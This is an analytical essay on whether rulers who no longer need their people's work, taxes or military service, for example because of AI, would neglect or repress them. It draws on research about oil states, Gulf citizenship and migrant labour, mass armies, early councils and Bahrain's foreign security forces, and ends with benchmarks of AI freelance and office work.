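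Under a basic income paid out of AI revenue, as under the treaty, each death would save the state one payment. The danger would be small where courts and voters could protect people's lives as well as their payments. Where they couldn't, a ruler would usually have easier ways to save the money than killing, such as cancelling the scheme or taking away some people's citizenship. Paying the whole group a fixed total, divided among its surviving members, would remove the financial motive for killing some of them but not for killing all of them.

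### A ruler whom nobody can overthrow

Esteban and colleagues assume that each group's chance of winning is proportional to its size. Subjects facing an army of machines might have no chance at all. The extension of the model to that case, set out below, is not theirs, and it is untested because no ruler has yet been in that position.

Subjects who cannot win a war cannot demand anything in return for peace. The ruler gives them only what they need in order to work, or nothing if he doesn't want their labour. As long as they produce more than they cost, each death makes him poorer, so he has a reason to keep them alive and exploit them. When β reaches 0, he becomes indifferent to whether they live or die. He no longer gains from keeping them alive, but he wouldn't gain from killing them either, because he already keeps all the rents.

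In the last row of the table, by contrast, people also produced nothing but could still win a war, so the ruler had a strong motive to kill them. The order in which machines took over might therefore matter a great deal. If machines replaced workers before soldiers, subjects would for a time be worth little to the ruler but still able to overthrow him. If they replaced soldiers first, subjects would lose their bargaining power while their work was still valuable, and exploitation would be the greater danger.

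A small gain or loss from keeping subjects alive would also end a ruler's exact indifference. Let *k* be what the ruler loses in each period by having one more subject alive, even if he gives that person nothing. The subject might occupy land the ruler wants for solar panels, or use water he wants for cooling computers. Let *a* be what the ruler would give up in each period to keep that person alive, whether from sympathy, religious duty or pride in having a people to rule. When β is 0, he leaves his subjects alone if *a* is greater than *k*, and otherwise kills or expels them.

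Suppose a ruler receives 100 units of rent each period and has 60 subjects, each of whom costs him 0.01 units per period. Killing them all would save him 0.6 units, or 0.6% of his income. He will do it if killing is free and he cares only about his income, but not if he would give up even 0.02 units per period to keep each of them alive. In practice, killing them would cost something, which is another reason to leave them alone, though a patient ruler would give little weight to a one-off cost.

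Land has been a motive for murder even between neighbours. Hoeffler describes research in a part of north-western Rwanda where about 5% of the population died in the genocide, although an earlier survey had identified only one resident as Tutsi. Many of the victims were Hutu who owned more land than others and whom the survey had described as troublemakers or objects of jealousy. Their killers were poor farmers for whom an extra field made a large difference. A ruler with an automated economy might gain little from an extra field, unless his machines needed a great deal of land.

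A ruler could kill people without ordering it, just by giving them nothing. Farmers with their own fields, seed and tools might carry on much as before, trading with one another outside the ruler's economy, but a city of former office workers would starve within weeks.

To keep such people alive, he would have to pay for their food as well as put up with their presence. If food for one person costs *f* in each period, he provides it only if *a* is greater than *k* + *f*. With a food cost of 0.05 units, feeding all 60 would take 3% of his income. If rents grew tenfold and food cost the same, it would take 0.3%. He would need no more regard for his subjects than before, but a much richer ruler would presumably miss the money less. The model can't show whether rulers have such regard for people they don't need, which is a question for historical evidence.

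The model also assumes that subjects have no chance of winning, but even a small chance would matter. If they had one chance in a hundred of seizing the whole 100 units, the ruler's expected loss would be 1 unit in each period, more than the 0.6 units he could gain from their land. A ruler who exaggerated the danger would act as if it were real. With β at 0, he would lose no output by killing his subjects, and even if he cared about them enough to give up the gain from their land, he might not care enough to spare them despite his fear.

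Belonging to the ruler's own group would not offer much safety either. The model treats that group as a single decision-maker with shared interests, which makes sense while the ruler needs its members to fight for him. If machines did the fighting and the work, his 40 supporters would have no more leverage over him than the 60 people they had helped him defeat.

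## Taxes: how states that live on oil treat their people

The rulers of rentier states, who live on oil, are the closest existing case of rulers who do not live on their subjects' work, since no ruler has yet had machines that could do all of that work. They still need soldiers and officials, but they can pay them out of oil exports and collect little or nothing in tax.

### What repression costs a government that lives on taxes

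DeMeritt and Young (2013), in *A political economy of human rights*, argue that repression shrinks the tax base. Repression can remove people who threaten a government's hold on power, but it also reduces tax revenue. Prisoners and the dead pay no tax, and people who witness the repression may trust the government less and hide more of their income, since no government can check everyone's accounts. These losses matter little to a government that lives on oil, so DeMeritt and Young expect it to repress more than a government that relies on taxes and faces the same threat.

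To test this, they used data on 141 countries from 1977 to 1999. They measured violations of "personal integrity" with an index that covers unlawful killings by state agents, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment. In their version it runs from 0, where none occurs, to 8, where all four are common. They counted a country as an oil exporter if fuel brought in more than a third of its export revenue. They also allowed for differences in democracy, income, population, war, violent dissent and the previous year's repression.

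Oil exporters were more repressive, though the difference was mostly in the middle of the scale. Exporting oil made a country 5.8 percentage points less likely to score 2, which means some killings and disappearances but no torture or political prisoners. It made a country 6.2 points more likely to score 4, which means disappearances are common and the state tortures some people. The chance of the worst score rose by only 0.1 points. The differences were larger when DeMeritt and Young compared the lowest oil and gas rents per person with the highest, but few countries are near the top of that range.

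They suggest that the effect is moderate because oil removes only the immediate loss a ruler suffers from repression. The victims' friends and relatives may still rebel later, so a cautious ruler holds back. If they are right, a ruler whose machines also protected him from revolt would lose this reason for restraint too.

The study does not show that fear of losing tax revenue is what restrains rulers. Jailing one person loses the treasury almost no tax, so that fear should mainly prevent large-scale violence. Exporting oil should therefore make the most difference to the worst scores, but it made the least. Oil also makes power more valuable. DeMeritt and Young cite research by Egorov and colleagues, who explain censorship in resource-rich countries by how much their leaders would lose if removed from power. A president who stands to lose billions has a reason to jail his rivals whether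 or not they pay tax.

The comparison may also make oil states look worse than they are. Oil raises a country's income per person, so a model that controls for income compares an oil state with a country that grew equally rich another way, perhaps through industry. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) criticises this practice in studies of health and schooling, because an oil state would probably have been much poorer without its oil. The criticism also applies to studies of repression, because poor countries generally repress more. Some of the apparent effect of oil may therefore come from repressive countries that oil made rich without otherwise changing them.

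### Whether taxpayers demand more

Taxes could also protect people by leading them to watch the government more closely. Two field experiments have tried to isolate this effect, which comparisons between countries can hardly do.

Weigel (2020), in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, studied Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo where most people had never been asked for a formal tax. Weigel randomly selected some of the city's 356 neighbourhoods, and the provincial government sent property tax collectors door to door in them. In these neighbourhoods, 11.6% of property owners paid the tax, compared with 0.1% in the others. People in the taxed neighbourhoods were also about 5 percentage points (31%) more likely to attend a town hall meeting or hand in an evaluation of the government, even though taking part cost the average resident about a day's household income.

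Nearly nine in ten owners in the taxed neighbourhoods still paid nothing, so the visits themselves may have made a difference. A government that can send someone to every door looks more capable, and people may think it worth complaining to.

In *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013), Paler reports an experiment with 1,863 people in Blora, an Indonesian district that expected income from a new oil field. She encouraged some to think of the district's budget as their own taxes and others to think of it as a windfall. Those who thought about taxes were more willing to monitor the budget and to act against the politicians in office. But people also cared about the misuse of windfalls once they had better information about the district's spending. If a government living on AI revenue had to publish its accounts, it might therefore face some of the same demands as one that lives on taxes.

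Neither experiment tested whether the government went on to treat people better. In Kananga, the government itself had invited people's opinions. A ruler who doesn't want to hear them can cancel the meeting, and one with enough oil can avoid prompting demands for a say by not taxing anyone.

### Whether oil keeps autocrats in power

Oil might also harm people by making rulers less accountable to them. There is more evidence on this, but it is more disputed. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argue that earlier studies mistook the effects of lasting differences between countries for effects of oil. A country with a long history of despotism might stay despotic with or without oil, and might also depend more on oil because despots had ruined its other industries. Haber and Menaldo followed countries over time, with data going back to 1800, and found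 that greater reliance on resources did not make them more authoritarian. Of 53 countries that relied on resources, 8 seemed to become less democratic as their resource income grew, 19 became more democratic, and 26 showed no clear pattern.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and objected that these 53 countries had no control group. Many countries became more democratic in the 1980s and 1990s, so an oil state could become more democratic and still be less democratic than it would have been without oil. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. With a higher threshold for counting as an oil producer, the ratio was five to one.

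Andersen and Ross also argue that two centuries of data hide a change in who received the money. Before 1918, no country produced at least $100 worth of oil per person in a year, in 2007 prices, and in 1949 only four did. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Then governments nationalised the industry, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Andersen and Ross find no strong evidence that oil hindered democracy before that change, but clear evidence that it did from about 1980.

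If nationalisation caused the change, that supports the idea that a ruler's independence matters, because oil would have done political damage only once rulers controlled the income. Andersen and Ross say they cannot prove this, because they lack reliable data on when each country's government took control. Their estimate also depends on the year in which they assume the effect of oil changed. If they use 1980, a large increase in oil income lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years, compared with 4.7 points if they use 1984.

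Other reviews mostly agree that oil helps autocrats, though not everywhere. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov 2013) combined the results of many studies and found that oil was linked to less democracy, but the link varied considerably by region and institutions. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2013) concludes that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. But a government can last for decades without becoming more brutal. *Oil Rents, Corruption, and State Stability*, a study of 30 oil exporters from 1992 to 2005, found that higher oil rents reduced political rights but improved civil liberties. It suggests that elites offered people more personal freedom to avoid sharing power and wealth.

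When oil production falls, a ruler depends on his people again, so falling production offers a test in the other direction. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) covers 36 countries whose production peaked and then fell for at least ten years. Fifteen years after the peak, their democracy scores were about 9 percentage points higher than the trend among oil producers predicted. Among countries whose production peaked after 1980, the gain was about 13 points. The scores had not been rising in the ten years before the peak, which makes it less likely that some slower change explains both the fall in production and the rise in scores.

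Government revenue began to fall a year after the peak, and protests and competitive elections soon increased. But state violence, including torture and political killings, did not change for about ten years, and then it fell sharply. If rulers refrained from violence mainly to protect their tax revenue, violence should have declined as soon as they needed taxes again. The delay suggests that people became safer from the government only after they gained the power to remove it. Violence may also have declined because rulers with less oil money were less able to pay their security forces.

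### The same oil income and very different lives

Equatorial Guinea and Oman each received just over $8,000 per person a year in resource rents between 1995 and 2014, according to Eibl and Hertog. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and each then spent decades under a single autocrat. Yet young children's chances of survival in the two countries diverged widely.

| Deaths of young children per 1,000 births | 1971 | 2010 | Regional average |
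|---|---|---|---|
| Oman | 159 | 9 | 32 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 263 | 109 | 89 |

In 2010 Equatorial Guinea's average income was about as high as Poland's, but almost all the oil money went to President Teodoro Obiang and the people around him. Most of the population stayed very poor, and apart from the security services the state barely functioned. In Poland, about 6 children in every 1,000 died before the age of five. Children in Equatorial Guinea were less likely to survive than those in the average country of sub-Saharan Africa, where most governments had far less money.

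The comparison with Oman is not perfectly fair. Obiang took over from an uncle who had killed or driven out a large part of the population, and substantial oil income came only in the 1990s, much later than in Oman. But by 2010 his government had been rich for more than a decade and could easily have paid for vaccines and clean water, so neglect caused most of these deaths.

Norway, by contrast, has put much of its oil money into a fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each inhabitant, according to *The Intelligence Curse*, and it remains a democracy. But oil provides only about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue. Most of the rest comes from high taxes that depend on people working and spending. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can handle a large windfall, but not how its government would behave if it no longer needed taxpayers.

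### Citizens and migrants in the Gulf

The small Gulf monarchies come closer to not needing their citizens' work at all. In Qatar, about one in ten residents is a citizen, and foreigners hold well over nine-tenths of the jobs. In Kuwait, the state employs roughly four in five working citizens, often in offices that could run with far fewer staff. Both governments give citizens free schooling and health care and charge them no income tax. On a simple reading of the argument about AI, we would expect these rulers to neglect their citizens.

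The economy cannot do without the migrants who build the towers and clean the houses, yet they are often treated much worse than citizens. Under the sponsorship system, *kafala*, a migrant's right to stay in the country is tied to an employer. A builder from Nepal may borrow heavily to pay a recruiter, find on arrival that the wages are lower than promised, and be unable to leave because his employer has his passport. Since 2018, Qatar has changed its laws to let most workers leave the country or change jobs without their employer's permission, but workers still commonly complain of unpaid wages and of retaliation when they try to leave.

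This contrast is evidence against the simple claim that rulers treat people well because they need their work. It fits the earlier evidence on forced labour, where people gained little from being needed if they were easy to replace and could not leave. The Gulf economies need migrants as a group, but an employer can replace any one of them from a very large pool of poor workers abroad. When the United Arab Emirates made it easier in 2011 for migrants to change employers at the end of a contract, the economists Naidu, Nyarko and Wang found that the earnings of those already in the country rose, even though the need for their labour had not grown.

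How a state treats people seems to depend more on their citizenship than on their usefulness. Kuwait also has around 100,000 stateless residents, known as Bidoon, whose families mostly failed to register as citizens when the country became independent. The state needs their work no more than it needs citizens' work, and it has the same oil money to spend on them, yet it restricts their access to public jobs, schools and documents. A ruler who provides generously for all citizens can still decide who is a citizen. Since 2024 Kuwait's government has stripped tens of thousands of people of their nationality, many of them women who had acquired it by marriage.

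The rulers also still need their citizens to some extent. Citizens staff much of the police, the army and the upper civil service, and the ruling families want their loyalty. If AI took over those jobs too, the citizens of Qatar would lose some of the leverage they still have over their ruler. The migrants would probably lose their jobs and go home, escaping abusive employers but also losing wages that support families in Nepal or Bangladesh.

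### Why some rulers share the money

It is cheaper to be generous to a few hundred thousand citizens than to many millions. Nigeria's oil income is large but comes to only a few hundred dollars a year for each inhabitant, so even an honest government there could not spend as much on each person as Qatar does. But population size cannot explain why Oman and Equatorial Guinea treat their people differently, since both have small populations and their oil rents per person were almost the same.

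**Kinship.** Gulf rulers are tied to many of their citizens by marriage, tribe and long acquaintance, and may find it harder to let them go hungry. But Obiang also looked after his relatives, and this did not help the rest of his country. Oman doesn't fit this explanation well either. Sultan Said, who ruled when oil exports began in the 1960s, came from the same family as his generous successor and had the same ties to his people, yet in 1968 he gave 75% of his budget to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. He told British diplomats that they had lost India because they had educated the people.

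Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had an honest civil service long before it found oil. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, compared 12 countries that had an oil shock with weighted averages of similar countries that did not. Most of the 12 became less democratic in the long run, but those that were already highly democratic did not. This supports the view that elections can survive when a government needs its voters' taxes less.

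Institutions explain less in the Gulf. Before oil, Kuwait's ruler relied on merchants for customs duties and loans, and in 1938 they obtained an elected council, which he soon dissolved. The political scientist Jill Crystal argues that once oil meant the ruler no longer needed their money, the merchants gave up their claim to a say in government in return for a share of the wealth. Many people fear or hope that AI will likewise make them richer but less powerful.

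Eibl and Hertog think fear of revolt best explains why some oil-rich rulers are generous. In their account, a ruler with oil would rather keep the money, and shares it only when an organised movement with mass support threatens to take over the state. Oil makes sharing easier because he can pay for schools and soldiers at the same time.

The main case is Oman. A rebellion began in the southern region of Dhofar in 1965, and by 1968 the rebels aimed to overthrow the sultan, Said, and the rulers of neighbouring states. Their chief complaint was that the country remained backward while oil money came in. In 1970, after attacks had spread to the north, Said's son Qaboos deposed him with British support. Between 1970 and 1973, the number of schools rose from 3 to 68 and the number of clinics from 13 to 29. British records show that Qaboos saw development as a way to prevent revolution, but also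 that he had complained about his father's indifference to the people, so conscience may have played a part. His British advisers may also have influenced him.

To see whether the pattern held elsewhere, Eibl and Hertog compared countries that faced such movements with weighted combinations of countries that did not. In oil-rich states, the share of young people in secondary school was about 15 percentage points higher over the 15 years after the threat began than in the comparison groups. Access to health care also became more equal. They found no consistent improvement in countries without much oil, or where rebels only wanted to break away. The schooling estimate rests on just nine oil-rich countries. The result also held for left-wing movements but not for religious or far-right ones, so it may depend on rebels demanding a fairer distribution of wealth.

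The same threats also led governments to use more physical repression, in both oil-rich and oil-poor countries. Rulers built schools for the majority while imprisoning rebels. A threat from below could therefore make a ruler both less neglectful and more violent, which is a reason to consider neglect and repression separately.

None of these explanations covers every case. In Norway, voters already had power and kept it. In Oman, the ruler did not need his people's taxes, but they gained schools after they frightened him. Equatorial Guinea had neither strong institutions nor a mass movement able to threaten Obiang. In each of the better cases, people had some power over the government besides the revenue they produced.

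### How far AI income would resemble oil income

Oil and AI would both bring in a lot of money from a few places that a small number of people can control, so a government could live on either without most people's cooperation. Equatorial Guinea shows that a ruler in that position can let children die even though he has plenty of money to save them.

The comparison with oil states depends on who owns the AI. In most countries the law gives underground oil to the state, but private companies own the leading AI systems. A closer parallel is the oil industry before the 1970s, when foreign companies kept most of the profits and oil had no clear effect on democracy. A government that could not make AI companies pay would not become independent of its people just because the companies were rich. It might lose its income tax revenue and get little to replace it, particularly if the companies were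 based abroad.

Oil has also left most people able to earn a living in other ways. A farmer in Equatorial Guinea gets nothing from the wells, but he can still sell his cassava, and a future government could tax him. If AI did nearly all work more cheaply, people without property would have less to fall back on, and losing a state payment would harm them more. Falling AI income also wouldn't force rulers to turn back to their people for money, whereas falling oil production did in the countries that Andersen and colleagues studied.

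Rulers' fear of revolt may be the protection that AI would weaken most. *The Intelligence Curse* cites the work on Oman but doubts that autocracies with advanced AI would act as Oman did, because surveillance could detect a rebellion early and autonomous drones could defeat it. It adds that a ruler who shares wealth out of fear can stop once the danger has passed. Eibl and Hertog expect welfare programmes to outlast the threat that produced them, since cutting them would give people something to unite against. That has held in Oman for half a century, but Omani rulers have never been sure they were safe from an angry public.

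## Soldiers and officials: what rulers paid for service

Rulers who can pay for an army with oil income still need people to serve in it. For roughly a century from the 1860s, governments in Europe, North America and Japan needed huge numbers of ordinary men to fight for them. Over the same period, they gave ordinary people schools, medical care and benefits, and most extended the vote. Many scholars think the need for soldiers helped produce these gains. Most of these states now need far fewer soldiers, so we can check whether people kept the gains after the need fell.

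### Why armies grew and then shrank

Before the railway, an army had to get most of its food from the land it marched through. A very large force would soon eat all the food in a district, so rulers had little reason to call up millions of men. Trains could carry that many men and keep them supplied with food and shells.

In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2012), Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage measured how much difference this made. They collected figures on the armed forces of 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000, and used only the years when a country was at war.

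| Century | Average size of armed forces in war years | Average share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

In 1859 France became the first country to make major use of railways in a war. Onorato and colleagues compared each great power with itself over time and found that after that year armed forces were about 2 million men larger, and their share of the population was 2.1 percentage points higher. After 1970, around the time modern cruise missiles appeared, the share fell by 2 points, nearly reversing the earlier rise. The French Revolution, which many historians credit with inventing the mass army, made no clear difference across the great powers.

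The evidence for the fall is weaker than the evidence for the rise, because great powers have fought few wars since 1970 and the figures cannot separate the effect of precise missiles from that of nuclear weapons. The published article, *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), reaches the same conclusions.

For most of this period, rulers did not need most men as soldiers. Many rulers hired foreigners, who made up about half of the Dutch army in the seventeenth century and over four-fifths of the troops under Swedish command in several battles of the Thirty Years' War. Where states conscripted their own people, well-off men could usually pay a substitute to serve for them. Governments closed most of these loopholes only when armies became enormous. Austria-Hungary made conscription universal in 1868, and Russia did so in 1874.

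### What states gave the people who fought

A ruler who recruits soldiers from the whole population has an interest in keeping it healthy. In 1828 a Prussian general, Heinrich Wilhelm von Horn, complained to his king that child labour in the Rhineland's textile mills was leaving the army short of recruits. Prussia's first labour protection law, passed in 1839, banned factory work for children under nine and limited the hours of older children.

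Army doctors later found out how unhealthy people were. In Austria-Hungary, 70% of recruits failed their first medical examination in 1912. In British industrial cities such as Leeds and Sheffield, nearly half of the men who tried to enlist between 1897 and 1901 were unfit. These results alarmed politicians who had never worried much about slums, and from 1906 British councils could provide school meals for poor children.

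Armies also wanted recruits who could read orders and manuals, and governments used schools to teach patriotism to boys who might have to die for the country.

Rulers who took this interest in people's welfare could still be extremely cruel to others. In Japan, 40% of young men failed the army's medical examination in 1935, and army leaders pressed for a health ministry. By 1938 the country had a welfare ministry and a national health insurance law. The army did not depend on the health of people in China, and its soldiers had just massacred civilians in Nanjing.

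The need for recruits cannot explain everything that states provided, such as pensions for men too old to fight. Scholars therefore argue that states also wanted to keep people willing to fight and to work for the war. A 1916 German law obliged men aged 17 to 60 to work in the war economy. In return, it gave trade unions seats on arbitration boards and set up workers' committees in large firms.

People who had risked their lives could also claim something in return. In 1918, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men aged 21 or over, and to those aged 19 or 20 who had served in the war. But sacrifice in war was not the only reason governments extended the vote. The Netherlands and Sweden stayed neutral and also extended it around the end of the war, partly because their governments feared revolution.

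The same argument helped to raise taxes on the rich. Poor men had to risk their lives, so people argued that rich men who stayed at home should at least give money. During and just after the First World War, the top rate of income tax rose from 7% to 77% in the United States, from about 8% to 60% in Britain and from 2% to 50% in France.

The political scientists Herbert Obinger and Carina Schmitt scored countries by how hard the Second World War had hit them, using casualties, economic losses and the length of the fighting. The countries hit harder spent more on welfare afterwards. Much of this spending met the needs of widows, orphans and disabled soldiers, so it isn't all evidence of a bargain between rulers and the people they needed.

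*Warfare and Welfare* (Obinger, Petersen and Starke, 2018) compares 14 countries between about 1860 and 1960, including neutral and occupied ones. It concludes that both world wars are essential to understanding several aspects of the welfare state. But war was only one of several causes. Sweden stayed out of both wars and still built one of the most generous welfare states in the world, because it had a strong labour movement. War devastated Japan, but the left was weak there and people continued to rely heavily on private provision.

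Wartime promises also depended on someone being able to enforce them. In 1942 the British government published the Beveridge Report, a plan for social insurance after the war, and voters then elected a Labour government that carried out much of it. Nazi Germany also promised its people a vast welfare state after victory. It lost, so we can't know whether it would have kept that promise, but German voters had no way to force it to.

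The need for soldiers did far more harm than the history of the welfare state suggests. The two world wars killed over 60 million people, including many of the men whose health had concerned the generals, and states could not have fought on that scale without conscripts.

### Whether the gains outlived the mass army

The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, largely because it was drafting men under 21 to fight in Vietnam. It ended the draft in 1973 but did not raise the voting age again. Britain stopped calling men up in 1960 and kept its National Health Service. France and Germany ended peacetime conscription in 2001 and 2011, and their citizens lost no political rights.

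Welfare spending kept rising, from an average of around 15% of GDP in OECD countries in 1980 to around 20% in 2019. The rise overstates how generous governments were, because populations had aged and more people were claiming pensions. Some benefits became less generous. Britain abolished the earnings-related part of its unemployment benefit in 1982, and Sweden cut its unemployment benefit from 90% of previous earnings to 80% in 1993.

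Taxes on the rich fell much further. Between 1979 and 1988, the top rate of income tax dropped from 83% to 40% in Britain and from 70% to 28% in the United States. We would expect this if high rates had rested on the idea that the rich should match the soldiers' sacrifice. But governments also feared that investors would move their money abroad, and many economists had come to think that high rates did more harm than good. Whatever the reason, having the vote was not enough to preserve a policy that benefited most voters.

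The end of the mass army therefore did little damage to the vote or to the main welfare programmes. But political scientists who study war and welfare suggest a slower effect. The politicians who took over from the 1980s onwards had not lived through a world war and may have felt less strongly that the state should protect everyone. Private pensions and insurance became more important again in the 1990s, but slow growth and high unemployment in much of Europe at the time would have put pressure on welfare spending anyway.

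One objection is that these states still needed their people. A government that no longer wanted a young man as a soldier still wanted him to work and pay taxes, and he could vote against it if it closed the local hospital. We therefore can't infer from the end of one need what would happen if AI removed them all.

Pensioners come closer to that situation. Retired people do little paid work, cannot fight and usually receive more from the state than they pay in tax, yet rich democracies spend more on them than on almost any other group. Their votes protect them, and most workers also have a stake in protecting them, because they expect to grow old and have parents who already are. If AI did all the work, voters could no longer support the unemployed in the hope that they would contribute later, but everyone would share an interest in generous payments. Pensioners are good evidence that voters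 can look after people the economy doesn't need, at least while the vote still controls the government.

We can be much less confident that people will keep what they have won if they cannot defend it. German trade unions gained recognition in 1916, and they kept and extended it until the Nazis abolished the unions in 1933. The new government would soon need more soldiers and armaments workers than ever, but it had found other ways to control them. Being needed did not protect the unions from a ruler they could neither remove nor resist.

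### Why early rulers asked before they taxed

Rulers have also needed what their subjects know. A king who wants a share of the harvest has to find out how large it is, and the farmers have good reason not to tell him.

Stasavage (2020), in *The Decline and Rise of Democracy*, argues that many early societies had councils partly because rulers did not know how much the fields had produced, and so how much tax they could collect. A ruler who guessed too low lost revenue, and if he guessed too high, people might rebel or move away. Villagers on a council knew the size of the harvest, so the ruler gave them a say in return for information and help collecting the tax. Stasavage calls this early democracy, though in many places only a small elite took part.

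He gives two other conditions that favoured councils. Members had to be able to travel to the meetings, so councils were more common in small societies. The ruler also had to need his people more than they needed him, for example when he wanted them to fight but could not force them to, or when they could easily move elsewhere.

Ahmed and Stasavage (2020), in *Origins of Early Democracy*, tested the point about information on a standard sample of societies described by anthropologists. An official who inspects one field can estimate the yield of the others if all the land in the area is equally good, but not if the soil changes every few hundred metres. If information mattered, councils should have been more common where land quality varied more from place to place, and the study found that they were. This is only a correlation, and varied land may have encouraged councils in other ways,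 for instance by making it harder for any one person to dominate an area.

Some rulers relied on officials instead of asking their subjects. These officials owed their jobs to the ruler, who sent them to measure fields and grade the soil. Writing let them keep records, and geometry helped them survey. According to Stasavage, a ruler with a bureaucracy could also conscript people without offering them political rights. A review of his book in Diplomacy & Commerce puts the highest tax take of Song China at about 10% of yearly output, compared with barely 1% for the rulers of medieval Europe. These are rough estimates, but the gap is large.

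Consultation was therefore more fragile than the vote was after the era of mass armies. Rulers often stopped consulting once officials could supply the information. Stasavage thinks the outcome depended on whether councils or the bureaucracy came first. Where councils were well established before the bureaucracy, as in England, the two could develop together and the council could keep some control over the officials. In places like China, where the bureaucracy came first, the ruler had no reason to create a rival to it.

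France's national assembly, the Estates General, was much older than the officials who collected taxes for the later kings, but that did not protect it. The crown ruled without it from 1614 until 1789, and called it again only because the king was close to bankruptcy and needed consent to new taxes. Some scholars also doubt that weak rulers produced strong parliaments. They argue that a parliament mattered only if the king was powerful enough to make the nobles attend and pay taxes, because the nobles then had a reason to fight over how he spent the money.

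This doesn't show that the people rulers consulted were safe from cruelty. Consultation gave some people a way to object, but how they used it depended on who they were. A council of landowners, for example, might help a king tax the peasants more heavily.

### Foreign police and soldiers in Bahrain

A ruler can also hire foreigners as soldiers and police instead of relying on his own people. In Bahrain, a small island kingdom in the Persian Gulf, the ruling Al Khalifa family are Sunni Muslims, while 55 to 60% of citizens are Shia. The government recruits very few Shia into its security forces.

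*Bahrain's Fragility and Security Sector Procurement* (Vittori 2019) cites a leaked list from 2009 of more than 1,000 people who worked in the security forces. Only 4% were Shia and 64% were not citizens. Most of the foreigners in the forces are Sunnis from Pakistan, Jordan, Syria and Yemen.

Barany (2020), in *Foreign Contract Soldiers in the Gulf*, explains that foreign soldiers seldom take part in coups and that a government can dismiss them without upsetting voters or tribes. They also have few friends or relatives among the population, so rulers can use them against citizens with more confidence. Many of the Pakistanis in Bahrain speak hardly any Arabic, so protesters find it difficult even to plead with them.

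In February 2011 more than 100,000 people in Bahrain, which had fewer than 600,000 citizens, joined protests for democratic reform. The month before, Tunisia's army had declined to save its president from a similar movement. But Bahrain's king did not have to rely on men who might sympathise with the crowd. According to Barany, the government used mainly Pakistani personnel against the protesters. Saudi troops and Emirati police arrived in March, and the government declared martial law. It bulldozed the protest camp and arrested the protest leaders, as well as doctors who had treated the wounded. Thousands of people lost their jobs, nearly all with the state or companies linked to it.

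A commission of inquiry appointed by the king counted 35 deaths in the first two months, five of them caused by torture. The repression was severe but fell short of mass killing. The king could crush the movement because he had forces that would obey him, and after that he had little reason to kill thousands more. Rulers can also kill on a large scale without hiring foreigners. In Syria, where protests began a few weeks later, the government relied mostly on Syrian soldiers, and its war killed hundreds of thousands of people.

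The state also neglected the Shia population. Vittori describes Shia villages without paved roads, where charities rather than the state provide many basic services. In a 2009 survey, Shia citizens were much more likely than Sunnis to report trouble getting medical treatment or enrolling a child in a state school. Vittori cites the political scientist Justin Gengler, who argues that a ruler with limited oil money gets more for it by rewarding a small group of supporters than by trying to win over his opponents.

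The foreign recruits do not account for all of this. ADHRB (2017), a group that campaigns for human rights in Bahrain, traces the practice of hiring foreigners partly to British colonial rule, when British officers commanded a force of South Asian recruits. The ruling family distrusted the Shia majority long before 2011. It probably hired foreigners because it was already in conflict with its subjects, and having foreign forces then made it easier to avoid a compromise. According to NUS Middle East Institute's *The Baloch Network behind Bahrain’s Regime Stability*, the government wanted still more police and soldiers after the uprising but could find few loyal recruits at home, so it again looked abroad.

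Qatar relies on foreigners at least as heavily as Bahrain does. Barany reports that they make up as much as 85% of its armed forces, not counting officers and conscripts. Yet Qatar is much richer and is generous to its citizens, and its ruler does not regard any large group of them as enemies. Bahrain's king could treat most of his subjects badly because he did not need them as soldiers, but his hostility to them had another cause.

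Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates introduced conscription for male citizens between 2013 and 2017, although they could easily have hired more foreigners. Barany thinks they did it mainly to instil discipline and patriotism in young men. Rulers may value having a loyal and vigorous people in itself, or for the prestige of leading one, long after they stop needing their subjects for defence.

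Hired troops did not make the king of Bahrain independent either. He no longer needed his subjects' service, but he now needed foreign recruits, who have to be paid, and foreign governments. In *The Bahrain Defence Force*, Barany describes the monarchy as highly dependent on Saudi Arabia for its prosperity and security. The Saudi government did not want Bahrain's Shia majority to win power, so its support gave the king no reason to treat his subjects more gently.

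## How much of a ruler's dependence AI could remove

The king of Bahrain did not need his own subjects as soldiers, but he still needed soldiers from elsewhere. AI could free a ruler from needing anyone only if machines did the work, the fighting and the governing. By late 2026, AI could do a growing share of office work but very little of the physical work that keeps a country fed and a government in power.

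### Work and taxes

The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on 240 real freelance projects, such as drawing a floor plan or animating an advertisement. The projects have a combined value of $144,000, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of the projects. When the index came out less than a year earlier, the best system had done so on 2.5%.

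Newer models have done better on work from one office, the research institute Epoch AI. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI systems tasks that the institute's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. The two best models scored 65% on average, whereas in an earlier trial AI had failed every task that one of the institute's researchers gave it. Someone would still have to find and fix what the models got wrong, and even a perfect score would not mean that AI could do a whole job. Tests like the Remote Labor Index use clearly defined, self-contained tasks, as Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, but in most jobs someone first has to find out what the client wants.

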